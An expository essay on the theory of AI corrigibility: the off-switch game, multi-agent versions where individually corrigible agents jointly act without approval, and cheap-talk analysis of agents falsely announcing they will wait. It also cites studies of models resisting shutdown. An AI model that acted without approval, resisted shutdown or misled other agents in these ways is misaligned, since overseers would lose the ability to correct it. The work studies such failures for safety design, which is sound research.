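# Communication Between AI Agents, Corrigible Equilibria and Strategic Misrepresentation

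## The off-switch game and the question of communication

Researchers in AI safety call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Most of the theory of corrigibility deals with one system and one human overseer. But AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, increasingly work alongside other agents. An agent's best choice can then depend on what the others do, so an agent that would wait for human approval when working alone may not wait when other agents are present. If the agents could exchange messages first, they might all choose to wait, but they might also mislead one another. Whether communication helps, and under what rules, is an open problem in AI safety and game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose.

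### Corrigibility

The term "corrigibility" comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). *Corrigibility* lists four minimum requirements for a corrigible system. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

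Ordinary goal-directed design does not produce this behaviour. A system that maximises utility, a number that scores outcomes, can achieve more while running than while switched off under almost any way of scoring. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it an urge to survive. One could add a reward for shutting down whenever someone presses the button, but Soares and colleagues showed that the size of this reward is hard to set. If it is too low, the system gains by preventing the press, and if it is too high, the system gains by causing it, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers. In their simple model, a reward removes both incentives only if it exactly matches the utility the system could have obtained by carrying on, and even then the system is merely indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

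Current systems mostly stop when an operator tells them to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, and gave seven current models a tool for checking that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. No model complied every time, and the highest failure rate was 11.7%, for one open-weights model on command-line tasks. Researchers disagree about how worrying such findings are. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that the leading earlier experiment involved no significant harm, and that clearer instructions removed the resistance in a follow-up with three models. That seems a fair objection to treating the data as evidence of catastrophic risk. It matters less for the theory of incentives, which concerns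 what a system with given goals and beliefs would choose.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach from adjusting rewards. They considered an agent that wants what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. The agent has some action in view, worth an amount u to the human, and u may be positive or negative. It has three choices:

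- **act**: carry out the action without approval, which yields u;
- **wait**: propose the action and let the overseer decide, which yields u if the overseer approves and 0 otherwise;
- **off**: switch itself off, which yields 0.

The overseer knows u, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. In this setting, "corrigible" has a narrower meaning than in the 2015 list. An agent is corrigible if it considers waiting at least as good as either acting or switching itself off.

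Suppose first that the overseer never makes a mistake and so approves the action exactly when u is positive. Acting gives the agent the average of all the values of u it thinks possible. Waiting gives it the same average with every negative value replaced by zero. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting, and it is strictly the best choice if the agent thinks u could have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well. The overseer's decision is free information about the sign of u. The agent defers because it expects the overseer to know better, not out of obedience.

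Real overseers make mistakes, mostly where little is at stake. The usual way to model this is a softmax rule, under which the overseer approves an action worth u with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1).

The parameter β measures the overseer's irrationality. As β approaches 0, the overseer always decides correctly, and as β grows large, the decision becomes a coin toss. With β = 1, the overseer approves an action worth 3 about 95% of the time, an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time.

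A hypothetical example shows how such errors affect the agent's choice. Suppose the agent believes its action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting is then worth 0.2 on average, and waiting for a faultless overseer is worth 0.6. If β = 1, the overseer judges correctly 73% of the time and waiting is worth 0.33, which is still better than acting. If β = 5, the overseer is right only 55% of the time and waiting is worth 0.15, so acting is better. The agent stops waiting when the overseer's reliability drops below 60%, the agent's own confidence that the action is good. An agent of this kind defers to people as long as it considers them better judges than itself.

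### The threshold for a Gaussian belief

Beliefs rarely come down to two values. Most of the literature uses a Gaussian belief, the familiar bell curve, with a mean μ (the agent's best estimate of the action's value) and a standard deviation σ (its uncertainty). For this case Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved an exact rule. The agent waits if and only if

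|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

When the two sides are equal, the agent is indifferent between waiting and its best alternative. Beyond the threshold, it acts if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative.

Their proof shifts the bell curve, but the formula also follows from the two-value case. Each positive value x can be paired with its opposite, −x. Under the agent's Gaussian belief, the odds that the action is worth x rather than −x are e^(2μx/σ²). The odds that the overseer judges an action of that size correctly are e^(x/β). If μ is positive, waiting beats acting on every such pair when the overseer's odds are higher than the agent's, that is, when 1/β > 2μ/σ², or μ < σ²/(2β). If μ is negative, the same argument applies with "off" in place of "act".

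When σ = β = 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent with μ = 0.48 expects 0.48 from acting and 0.49 from waiting, so it waits. An agent with μ = 0.55 expects 0.55 from acting and about 0.53 from waiting, so it acts. The first agent's preference is so slight that a small change could reverse it. If the overseer were faultless, waiting would be worth about 0.68 to that agent, but the overseer's errors remove nearly all of the advantage over acting.

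A more certain agent defers less because it has less to learn from the overseer's decision. Halving σ to 0.5 cuts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.125. An agent also defers less to a less rational overseer, whose decision carries less information. Doubling β to 2 cuts the threshold to 0.25. Either change would make the agent with μ = 0.48 act, and sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible.

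Designers might secure deference by making agents very unsure of themselves, but an agent with exaggerated doubts chooses badly among the actions it might propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the agent creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss from exaggerating that uncertainty grows with the number of actions available.

A more basic worry concerns agents whose beliefs are wrong. Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about utility would be enough, since an agent can be open-minded about some facts and still resist correction of how it interprets them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small model. With probability 10%, a programming mistake flips a sign in the system's model of human reward, and the system does not know that this can happen. In half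 of those cases, the human loses 50 if the system follows its preferred course of action, and the system ignores the instruction to shut down because it calculates that everything is going well. That 5% chance of losing 50 outweighs the human's possible gains in the other cases, which are at most 2.

The original game also assumes that there is only one round and that the overseer sees everything relevant. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post, has an example with 100 rounds in which an agent does better by ignoring a first-round order to shut down, staying on and proposing something else. Letting the human reply "not this, but stay on" repairs that particular case. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the overseer sees everything relevant and found that even an agent assisting a perfectly rational human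 sometimes avoids shutdown. The threshold is therefore best read as describing what an agent chooses if it has this kind of belief and faces this kind of overseer once.

### Best responses and equilibria

With two agents, each agent's best choice may depend on the other's, so the analysis needs some vocabulary from game theory. Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, want to meet but cannot contact each other. Each can go to the café, go to the library or stay at home. In the table, the first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

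| Ann ↓ / Ben → | café | library | home |
|---|---|---|---|
| café | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| library | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| home | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player's best response is a choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Ben goes to the library, Ann's best response is to go there too. One choice strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff no matter what the other player does. For Ann, going to the café strictly dominates staying at home, so staying at home can't be her best response, whatever she believes about Ben's plans. Analysts can remove strictly dominated choices and study the smaller game that remains, where more choices may be dominated.

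A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. This game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither friend chooses at random. In one, both go to the café, and in the other, both go to the library. Both friends prefer meeting at the café, but if each expects the other at the library, each does better to go there, because going to the café alone gives a payoff of 0 instead of 1. The definition of equilibrium doesn't rule out the worse outcome, but a phone call would probably let the friends coordinate on the better one.

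When AI agents can each act, wait or switch themselves off, a corrigible equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent waits. A game may have no such equilibrium, or it may also have other equilibria, in which case the agents may not reach the corrigible one.

### Where the question comes from

Agrawal and colleagues extended the off-switch game to several agents and found that agents who would each wait if they were the only one may not wait when there are others. In their model, the agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. In their closing discussion, they raise the possibility of relaxing both assumptions and suggest that communication could let agents coordinate on corrigible equilibria, although such mechanisms "require careful design to prevent strategic misrepresentation". They were less hopeful in an earlier version of the paper, writing that richer structures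 such as communication "could support coordination or enable manipulation", depending on the mechanism.

Neither version includes a model of messages. The suggestion is plausible, but we cannot tell from it which equilibrium the agents would reach after talking, when one of them would gain by lying, or what design would prevent the lying. The 2015 definition of corrigibility does not answer these questions either. Its rule against deception protects the programmers, so an agent could technically comply with it while misleading another agent.

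Agents can tell each other what they intend to do and what they know. Agrawal and colleagues treat these separately, with a paragraph on agents that update their beliefs by watching each other or by sharing information. If an agent says "I will wait for approval" and the listener believes it, the listener changes its forecast of the speaker's choice but need not change its estimate of what each action is worth. A report of knowledge, such as "My tests suggest that this action would lose money", can change the listener's μ and σ, and so move the listener across the threshold for waiting even if everyone else's plans stay the same. Others can see from the speaker's actions whether it kept to an announced intention, but they may never discover a false report about private evidence if they can't see the evidence.

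## When corrigible agents have a corrigible equilibrium

The effect messages can have depends on what the agents would do without them. Agrawal and colleagues study the case without messages, in a model with one overseer and two agents, each with one action of its own.

### The game with two agents

Let u₁ be the value of the outcome if only agent 1 carries out its action, and u₂ the value if only agent 2 does. If neither does, the value is 0. If both do, the value is f(u₁, u₂), where f describes how the two actions combine. For two unrelated repairs, f might be the sum. Two discounts aimed at the same customers would probably be worth less than the sum, and two upgrades that work best together would be worth more.

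Both agents choose at the same moment. The overseer then decides about whichever agents waited.

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | act | wait | off |
|---|---|---|---|
| act | f | overseer picks u₁ or f | u₁ |
| wait | overseer picks u₂ or f | overseer picks 0, u₁, u₂ or f | overseer picks 0 or u₁ |
| off | u₂ | overseer picks 0 or u₂ | 0 |

The overseer knows the true values and follows the softmax rule extended to several options, picking each option with probability proportional to e^(value/β). A longer list of options makes a mistake more likely. Suppose β = 1 and both agents wait, with u₁ = 1, u₂ = −1 and f = 0. The best option is to run agent 1's action alone, but the overseer picks it only 53% of the time, compared with 73% if it were the only action proposed.

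Everyone receives the same payoff, so the agents want the same thing and differ only in their beliefs. Each agent calculates its expected payoffs from its own probability distributions for u₁ and u₂, so the two can expect different payoffs from the same outcome. The payoff matrix therefore has two numbers in each cell, one for each agent's expected payoff.

As in the single-agent game, waiting would be safe for any f if the overseer never erred, because an agent that waits leaves the overseer every option that would have remained if the agent had acted or switched itself off. Agrawal and colleagues present this as an ideal case in which the agents also know all the values, but waiting would be safe even if they didn't. The risk in this model therefore comes from the overseer's mistakes.

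### Individual and group corrigibility

Determining whether agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together requires one definition for a single agent and another for the group. An agent is individually corrigible if it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when every other agent is switched off. With Gaussian beliefs, this single-agent test is |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, applied to the agent's belief about its own action. The test does not depend on the agent's belief about the other agent's action.

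A group is corrigible if all agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every pure equilibrium, each agent weakly prefers waiting both to acting and to scrapping its action without asking. The group fails the second condition if some agent strictly prefers either alternative to waiting in even one pure equilibrium, however attractive the equilibrium with everyone waiting may be.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) calls a game corrigible only if it has a single Nash equilibrium and both agents ask for supervision in it. This standard gives a different result from the definition of Agrawal and colleagues when agents are indifferent. Suppose the combined value of two actions is the sum of their separate values, and both agents are exactly at the threshold, so that waiting and acting are equally good for each. Then every combination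 of waiting and acting is an equilibrium. The group is corrigible by the definition of Agrawal and colleagues, because neither agent strictly prefers to act, but it fails the test of Dable-Heath and colleagues because it has more than one equilibrium. The latter standard is safer for a designer who cannot control how an indifferent agent chooses.

In Dable-Heath and colleagues' model, each agent chooses between two moves or asks the human to choose for it, and the agents are unsure which of two games they are playing. When each agent has a best move in each game regardless of what the other does, both agents ask the human under a range of beliefs and levels of human rationality. As an example, they suggest two industrial robots that don't know which of two resources they should process.

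The results are stranger when one of the two possible games is like rock-paper-scissors, where each agent's best move depends entirely on the other's. A range with a single corrigible equilibrium still exists, but in some ranges an agent becomes less inclined to ask as the human becomes more rational. In the single-agent theory, by contrast, a more rational human always makes asking more attractive. Dable-Heath and colleagues found the effect by computing equilibria across a grid of beliefs and do not fully explain it, so it is hard to say how common it would be in other games.

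They also study a defender facing an attacker, where only the defender needs to be corrigible. As before, if the human is fully rational and on the defender's side, uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make asking the defender's best choice, and if the human chooses at random, asking is never strictly better than both of the defender's own moves.

### Why adding values preserves corrigibility

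In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, if the value f of both actions together is the sum u₁ + u₂, then each individually corrigible agent weakly prefers to wait whatever the other does, so both waiting is an equilibrium. If their individual preferences for waiting are strict, this is the only pure equilibrium.

The proof depends on a convenient property of the softmax rule. When both agents wait, the overseer's four options have the weights 1, e^(u₁/β), e^(u₂/β) and e^((u₁+u₂)/β). The last weight is the product of the two before it, so the total factorises:

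1 + e^(u₁/β) + e^(u₂/β) + e^((u₁+u₂)/β) = (1 + e^(u₁/β)) × (1 + e^(u₂/β)).

As a result, the overseer approves each action exactly as often as if it were the only one under consideration. The two requests do not interfere with each other. Agent 1's expected payoffs are then

- **act**: E[u₁] + X
- **wait**: E[u₁ × probability of approval] + X
- **off**: 0 + X

where E stands for the average under agent 1's beliefs and X is what agent 2 contributes. X depends on agent 2's choice. It equals E[u₂] if agent 2 acts, the value of letting the overseer decide about u₂ if agent 2 waits, and 0 if agent 2 switches itself off. But X is the same in all three lines, so it cancels when agent 1 compares its options, and what remains is the single-agent game.

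The argument does not need Gaussian beliefs, and it extends to any number of agents. Conversely, with additive values, a group is corrigible only if each member is individually corrigible. A designer could therefore test agents one at a time, provided their actions do not affect each other's value.

### The marginal contribution principle

With any other f, agent 2's part does not cancel. If agent 2 acts, the payoff is f(u₁, u₂) when agent 1 also acts and u₂ when agent 1 switches itself off. If agent 1 waits, the overseer chooses between the two. Subtracting u₂ from each payoff leaves z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂ for acting, 0 for switching off, and the overseer's choice between z and 0 for waiting. This is the original off-switch game with z in place of u. Agrawal and colleagues call the result the marginal contribution principle: if agent 2 acts, agent 1 is willing to wait if and only if it would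 pass the single-agent test for an action worth z.

When values add up, z is just u₁, so agent 1 faces the same decision as it does alone. Suppose the joint value also includes a constant, so that f = u₁ + u₂ + c. A positive c could be a bonus that arises only if both actions go ahead. Then z = u₁ + c, and agent 1's estimate moves by c. Agrawal and colleagues give an example with σ = β = 1, where the threshold is 0.5. An agent with μ = 0.4 waits when it is alone. If c = 0.15, its marginal contribution has a mean of 0.55, so it acts when it expects the other to act, even though its own action and its uncertainty about that action are unchanged.

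A negative c has the mirror-image effect. An agent with μ = −0.4 would normally let the overseer decide, but with c = −0.15 it would switch itself off if the other agent acted.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the additive result is "knife-edge rather than robust". This is true of the general guarantee, because for any nonzero c, however small, some individually corrigible agent is close enough to the threshold to cross it. But some groups can withstand a small interaction. An agent with μ = 0.1, for example, would not prefer to act alongside the other unless the bonus exceeded 0.4. Designers who cannot make values exactly additive could still look for corrigible agents that are far from the threshold.

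According to the formal theorem, there are some functions f and some beliefs for which each agent is individually corrigible but both waiting is not the *unique* equilibrium. This is narrower than the slogan that corrigibility does not compose. Both waiting may remain an equilibrium alongside a worse one, or it may stop being an equilibrium. The marginal contribution principle does not determine which, because it covers only the case where the other agent acts. If the other agent waits, the overseer has up to four options, and one has to calculate the payoffs directly.

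Agrawal and colleagues also report the same failures with several other functions, including weighted sums, maxima and minima, and describe failure as the norm. They leave the supporting plots to an extended version of the paper, so the worked cases are the better evidence for now.

### The advertising game

In their main example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns. Agent 1 controls campaign 1 and agent 2 controls campaign 2. A marketing manager with β = 1 oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, 40% for campaign 1 and 60% for campaign 2, so

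f(u₁, u₂) = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. These are the expected payoffs, with agent 1's estimate first:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | act | wait | off |
|---|---|---|---|
| act | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| wait | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

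Both agents are individually corrigible, by the same narrow margin as the single agent with μ = 0.48. But in the only pure equilibrium, both act. By their own estimates, both would do better if they both waited, which would be worth 0.39 to agent 1 and 0.40 to agent 2, compared with −0.10 and 0.10 when both act.

Both agents can end up acting even if only one initially has a reason to. If both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from acting, so it would wait if agent 1 did. But once agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects only 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too.

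Each agent is tempted to launch its own campaign early because it fears that the manager might mistakenly run only the other campaign, which it thinks would lose money. Launching early rules this out. Agent 1 gives up less by doing so than agent 2 would, because the manager can still decide whether to add campaign 2, which has 60% of the budget, compared with 40% for campaign 1.

The marginal contribution principle confirms that neither agent will wait if the other acts. For agent 1, z = 0.4(u₁ − u₂) has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32 under its beliefs, so the threshold is 0.16. For agent 2, the mean is 0.576 and the threshold is 0.36. Individually, the agents were just within their thresholds, but here both means are well above them because each agent's low opinion of the other's campaign also counts.

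Randomising would not help the agents either. Agrawal and colleagues restrict their claim to pure equilibria, but the matrix implies that both agents acting is the only equilibrium even if they may choose at random. For both agents, waiting strictly dominates switching off. With "off" removed, acting strictly dominates waiting for agent 1, and agent 2's best response is to act.

By the same formulas, the equilibrium depends on the shared budget and on the manager. If each campaign had its own budget, so that profits added up, waiting would be worth about 0.007 more to each agent than acting, whatever the other did, and both would therefore wait. With the shared budget, it is no longer an equilibrium for both agents to act if β falls below 0.625, because agent 2 then trusts the manager enough to wait even while agent 1 acts.

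Other beliefs lead to other outcomes under the same 40/60 split. When each agent rates its own campaign above the other's by the same gap, with the variances and β unchanged, both acting is an equilibrium whenever the gap is at least 0.6, as in the example, where it is 0.96. Agrawal and colleagues mapped the equilibria for a range of such beliefs and found a region in which both acting and both waiting are equilibria. They also found that when each agent expects the same from both campaigns, some beliefs produce no pure equilibrium. Under their definitions, such a group is neither corrigible, because both waiting is not an equilibrium, nor incorrigible, because that would require an equilibrium in which some agent strictly prefers not to wait.

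### The cyber crisis game

An earlier version of the paper has a different example, in which two nations' AI systems face a shared cyber threat. Here Agrawal and colleagues give each side 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, which also limits what the payoffs can be when one side acts and the other waits:

| Nation A ↓ / Nation B → | act | wait |
|---|---|---|
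| act | 3, 3 | at most 6, at most 3 |
| wait | at most 3, at most 6 | 6, 6 |

The limits follow because neither side can gain by departing from an equilibrium on its own. For the same reason, switching off does not improve on either outcome. Similarly, the two friends may end up at the library even though both would rather meet at the café.

Agrawal and colleagues point out that this game is not a direct example of their formal framework. They stipulated its payoffs, whereas the payoffs in the advertising game follow from beliefs, a function f and an overseer's error rate. It also involves two nations, and so two overseers. The game is a useful illustration of a coordination problem, but it is not evidence that real AI systems in a crisis would face these incentives. The better reason to take such cases seriously is that the advertising model, where the payoffs are derived, has a region in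 which it is an equilibrium for both agents to wait and also an equilibrium for both to act.

### Choosing a good equilibrium and removing a bad one

Waiting can be the only equilibrium, as it is for strictly corrigible agents whose values add up. It can also be one of several equilibria, as in the cyber crisis game, or not an equilibrium at all, as in the advertising game.

A small change of incentives can move the same two agents from one situation to another. Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for waiting but do not work out an example. Suppose the firm in the advertising game charges an agent a fixed amount whenever it launches its campaign without approval, by subtracting the charge from that agent's own payoff. Applying the charge to the matrix above gives:

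| Charge for acting without approval | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 | both act |
| 0.05 | both act; both wait |
| 0.10 | both wait |

With a charge of 0.05, agent 1 expects less from acting (0.36) than from waiting (0.39) if agent 2 waits. It is now an equilibrium for both agents to wait. But if agent 2 acts, agent 1 still expects more from acting (−0.15) than from waiting (−0.18). Agent 2 is in a similar position, so the old equilibrium, in which both act, survives. With a charge of 0.10, waiting is each agent's best choice whatever the other does, so the old equilibrium disappears.

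With the smaller charge, a good equilibrium exists, but whether the agents reach it depends on what each expects of the other. At a charge of 0.05, agent 1 should wait only if it thinks agent 2 is at least roughly as likely to wait as to act, while agent 2 needs only about a one-in-four chance that agent 1 will wait. Both would be better off if both waited, but an agent that waits alone does worse than one that acts. Dable-Heath and colleagues make the related point that, in games with several equilibria, the outcome in practice will depend on where the system starts, whether it can learn and how its designers built it.

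The larger charge leaves no bad equilibrium, so no assumption about the agents' expectations is needed. Group corrigibility requires this, at least for equilibria in which some agent strictly prefers not to wait. At a charge of 0.05, the agents might well coordinate on waiting every time, but the group would still not be corrigible by the definition. One can reasonably find that too strict, since a bad equilibrium does no harm if the agents reliably reach the good one. But that reliability is an additional claim about how the agents form their expectations, and it has to be established.

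Economists who design auctions and voting rules have dealt with the same distinction for decades. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that rules can make honest behaviour an equilibrium without making it the only one. In an election, if everyone believes that a candidate has no chance, voting for that candidate seems a waste, so the candidate loses as expected. In economics, the implementation problem is to find rules under which every equilibrium is good.

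An example in Maskin's *Mechanism Design* (2007) shows that a designer can sometimes bring about the best outcome without knowing which outcome is best. An energy authority must choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The right choice is oil in one state of the world and gas in another, and only Alice and Bob know which state they are in. If the authority asks them and tosses a coin when their answers differ, it learns nothing, because Alice, who prefers gas to oil, always names the state that leads to gas, and Bob always names the other.

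Maskin's alternative is to give each of them two moves and to attach an energy source to each of the four combinations:

| Alice ↓ / Bob → | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | oil | coal |
| bottom | nuclear | gas |

When oil is the correct choice, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas, so "left" is better for him whatever Alice does. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power, so she plays "top". When gas is correct, their preferences change so that "bottom" is always better for Alice, and Bob replies with "right". Each state has exactly one equilibrium, and it produces the correct energy source. Coal and nuclear power are never chosen, but they make the other moves unattractive.

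Here dominance works in the designer's favour, whereas in the advertising game it drove both agents to act. A charge for acting without approval uses the same logic, but it works only if the firm can detect unapproved launches and the charge matters to the agents. If the charge is too high, it will also keep an agent waiting when the overseer is a poor judge and waiting is a mistake, as in the example of the toddler with the off switch.

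### The limits of the model

The detailed results cover two agents, and only the additive theorem extends to larger groups. In the earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues say it is unclear whether adding agents makes failures worse or coordination easier. Their definition of group corrigibility also considers only pure equilibria, in which no agent chooses at random. This makes no difference in the advertising game, where every equilibrium is pure, but predictions for games without a pure equilibrium have to allow for random choice. Dable-Heath and colleagues allow for it, and some of the equilibria they computed involve agents choosing at random.

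The assumption of a single overseer is favourable too. Agrawal and colleagues note that it also covers several overseers who share interests and can coordinate, but expect greater difficulties when overseers want different things. Two rival nations would be an example.

The agents' beliefs are fixed, and each agent knows the other's. In the advertising game, agent 1 knows that agent 2 thinks well of campaign 2 and badly of campaign 1, yet it does not doubt its own opinion. That might be reasonable if each agent thought the other was simply biased, but it would be odd if the other's opinion rested on evidence. Learning from the overseer could also change the outcome. Dable-Heath and colleagues conjecture that agents who observe a fallible human's decisions will become increasingly sure of what the human wants and eventually stop asking.

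## Announcing an intention to wait

In the cyber crisis game, both sides do best if they both wait for approval, but each will act if it expects the other to act. The two AI systems could try to prevent this by telling each other that they intend to wait. Economists call such messages cheap talk if they are free to send, non-binding and impossible to check.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that a message can change everyone's payoffs even if sending it has no direct effect on them, because the listener may respond to it. So an agent that says it will wait has a reason to tell the truth if a misled listener would make a choice that also hurts the agent.

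### How talk could select the better equilibrium

Ann and Ben, the friends who want to meet, show how the argument works. Both prefer the café to the library, but either meeting place is an equilibrium. Suppose that Ann can now phone Ben, and she says, "I'm going to the café." Farrell and Rabin's reasoning leads to a meeting at the café if five premises hold:

1. Ben understands the words and takes their usual meaning as his starting point. He need not believe them yet.
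2. The message is self-committing: if Ben believes it, Ann's best choice is to carry it out. This holds because Ben would go to the café, where Ann would get 2 by joining him and 0 by going to the library.
3. The message is self-signalling: Ann wants Ben to believe it only if it is true. This holds too. If she were secretly going to the library, sending Ben to the café would cost her the meeting.
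4. Ben believes any message that passes both tests, and Ann knows that he does.
5. Ann picks the message that serves her best.

Ann can therefore secure her highest payoff by naming the café, and Ben's interests are the same as hers. Talking can also lead to a better outcome than following convention. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two colleagues want to have dinner together, and the town's best-known meeting place is a mediocre restaurant at the railway station. They might both go there if they didn't talk, since each would expect the other to think of it, but a conversation lets them agree on somewhere better.

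The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is an assumption about how people treat language and does not follow from rationality alone. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes another model by Farrell, in which one player suggests what everyone should do. The others believe the suggestion if following it would be rational for everyone who believed it. Farrell proved, without assuming that the players would reach an equilibrium, that if some equilibrium gives the speaker the highest payoff that rational play allows, the speaker must get that payoff. In the cyber crisis game this payoff is 6, so a side that proposed joint waiting would get it. However, the model does not cover whether the speaker is sincere, which is the disputed point.

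Coordination is harder when the speakers disagree about which equilibrium is better. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) considered firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and found that talk produces only partial coordination if their interests conflict even slightly. According to Crawford, more rounds of talk help in such games, but even an unlimited number removes only part of the loss from imperfect coordination.

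The two nations in the cyber crisis game do not have this conflict, because both prefer waiting together to acting together. It could arise in other off-switch games. Agrawal and colleagues' map of equilibria for the advertising model shows that some beliefs lead to two pure equilibria, and in each, one agent waits while the other switches itself off. If each agent wanted its own campaign to be the one that reached the manager, their announcements would conflict.

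### Messages that everyone ignores

Suppose that the two systems in the cyber crisis game send each other random messages, ignore the messages they receive, and act. Neither gains by choosing its words more carefully, because the other ignores them, or by listening, because the words are random. This is also an equilibrium, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. Every game with cheap talk has one, however closely the players' interests align.

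Game theorists have several standard methods for discarding implausible equilibria, but Crawford explains that they do not rule out the babbling equilibrium, because they compare payoffs and cheap-talk messages have no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin reject babbling for a different reason. They call it absurd for people who share a language to treat a clear and credible statement as noise.

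That seems right for two friends on the phone, but it is less obvious for AI agents from different developers. Agents that communicate in English presumably start from the ordinary meaning of the words, as people do. But a developer may have good security reasons for making an agent disregard what strangers tell it, and two agents built this way would ignore each other's messages, as in a babbling equilibrium.

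If a game has an equilibrium in which both agents act, adding a round of cheap talk does not remove it, because the agents can ignore the talk and play as before, in a babbling equilibrium. A group that fails the definition of group corrigibility because of a bad equilibrium will therefore still fail it when its members can talk. Talk might, however, make the agents more likely to reach the good equilibrium.

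### Aumann's objection

Agrawal and colleagues did not analyse messages in the cyber crisis game, but their payoffs are enough to test the announcement "I will wait". If one side acts and the other waits, the side that acts gets 4 and the side that waits gets 2. The speaker's payoffs are therefore:

| Speaker's choice | Listener waits | Listener acts |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 6 | 2 |
| act | 4 | 3 |

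The announcement is self-committing because if the listener believes it, the listener will wait, and the speaker then gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting. But it is not self-signalling, because a speaker that intends to act also wants the listener to believe the announcement. That speaker gets 4 if the listener waits and 3 if the listener acts.

A speaker that intends to act would not gain by admitting it either, since the listener would then act as well. Every speaker therefore has a reason to say "I will wait", whatever it plans to do. A listener could conclude that the statement is no evidence of the speaker's plan. If the listener trusts it and waits but the speaker acts, the listener gets 2 instead of the 3 it could have had by acting.

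Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, raised this objection with a game that Farrell and Rabin retell as a stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the one who hunts rabbits gets 8 and the one who hunts stag gets nothing. Even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits wants the other to hunt stag, because he then has the rabbits to himself. Both will therefore promise to hunt stag whatever they plan to do, so Aumann concluded that their agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

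One reply concerns whether a speaker first decides what to do or what to say. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that Farrell found the objection compelling if a player chooses an action and then a message. The objection is less clearly compelling if the message comes first, because a speaker that has just said "I will wait" and expects to be believed now does best by waiting. The order could matter for software, since an agent that settles on a plan and then writes a message to support it is in the position Aumann describes, while an agent that announces first and plans afterwards is not.

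Charness adds that both views are internally consistent. A speaker that expects to be believed has no reason to lie about waiting, because acting while the listener waits yields 4 and keeping its word yields 6. It will lie only if it has already decided to act, presumably because it doubts that the listener will wait. Aumann's argument thus holds if agents distrust each other's announcements and Farrell's holds if they trust them, but neither argument establishes which is the case.

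Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of the objection but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. They point to firms that compete repeatedly. If one firm proposes that both cut their output to raise prices, the proposal can be self-committing, because each firm will stick to the deal as long as the other does. It is not self-signalling, because a firm would like its rival to cut output whether or not it cuts its own. Yet competition law forbids such conversations, and experiments generally support the concern that they work.

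### Changing the payoffs to make the message credible

A designer who does not want to rely on trust could change the payoffs. In the cyber crisis game, "I will wait" becomes self-signalling if the payoff for acting against a waiting agent falls below 3. Suppose it is 2.5. A speaker that intends to act then prefers that the listener also act, because it gets 3 when both act, so it no longer has a reason to pretend it will wait. A speaker that intends to wait still wants the listener to know this. If the payoff is exactly 3, a speaker that intends to act does not care what the listener believes.

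The penalty has to apply specifically to acting while the other side waits. A flat charge for any unapproved action would lower the payoffs of 4 and 3 equally, so a speaker that intended to act would still gain 1 by misleading the listener. A flat charge above 1 would instead make waiting better even if the other side acts, so the agents would have no need to talk.

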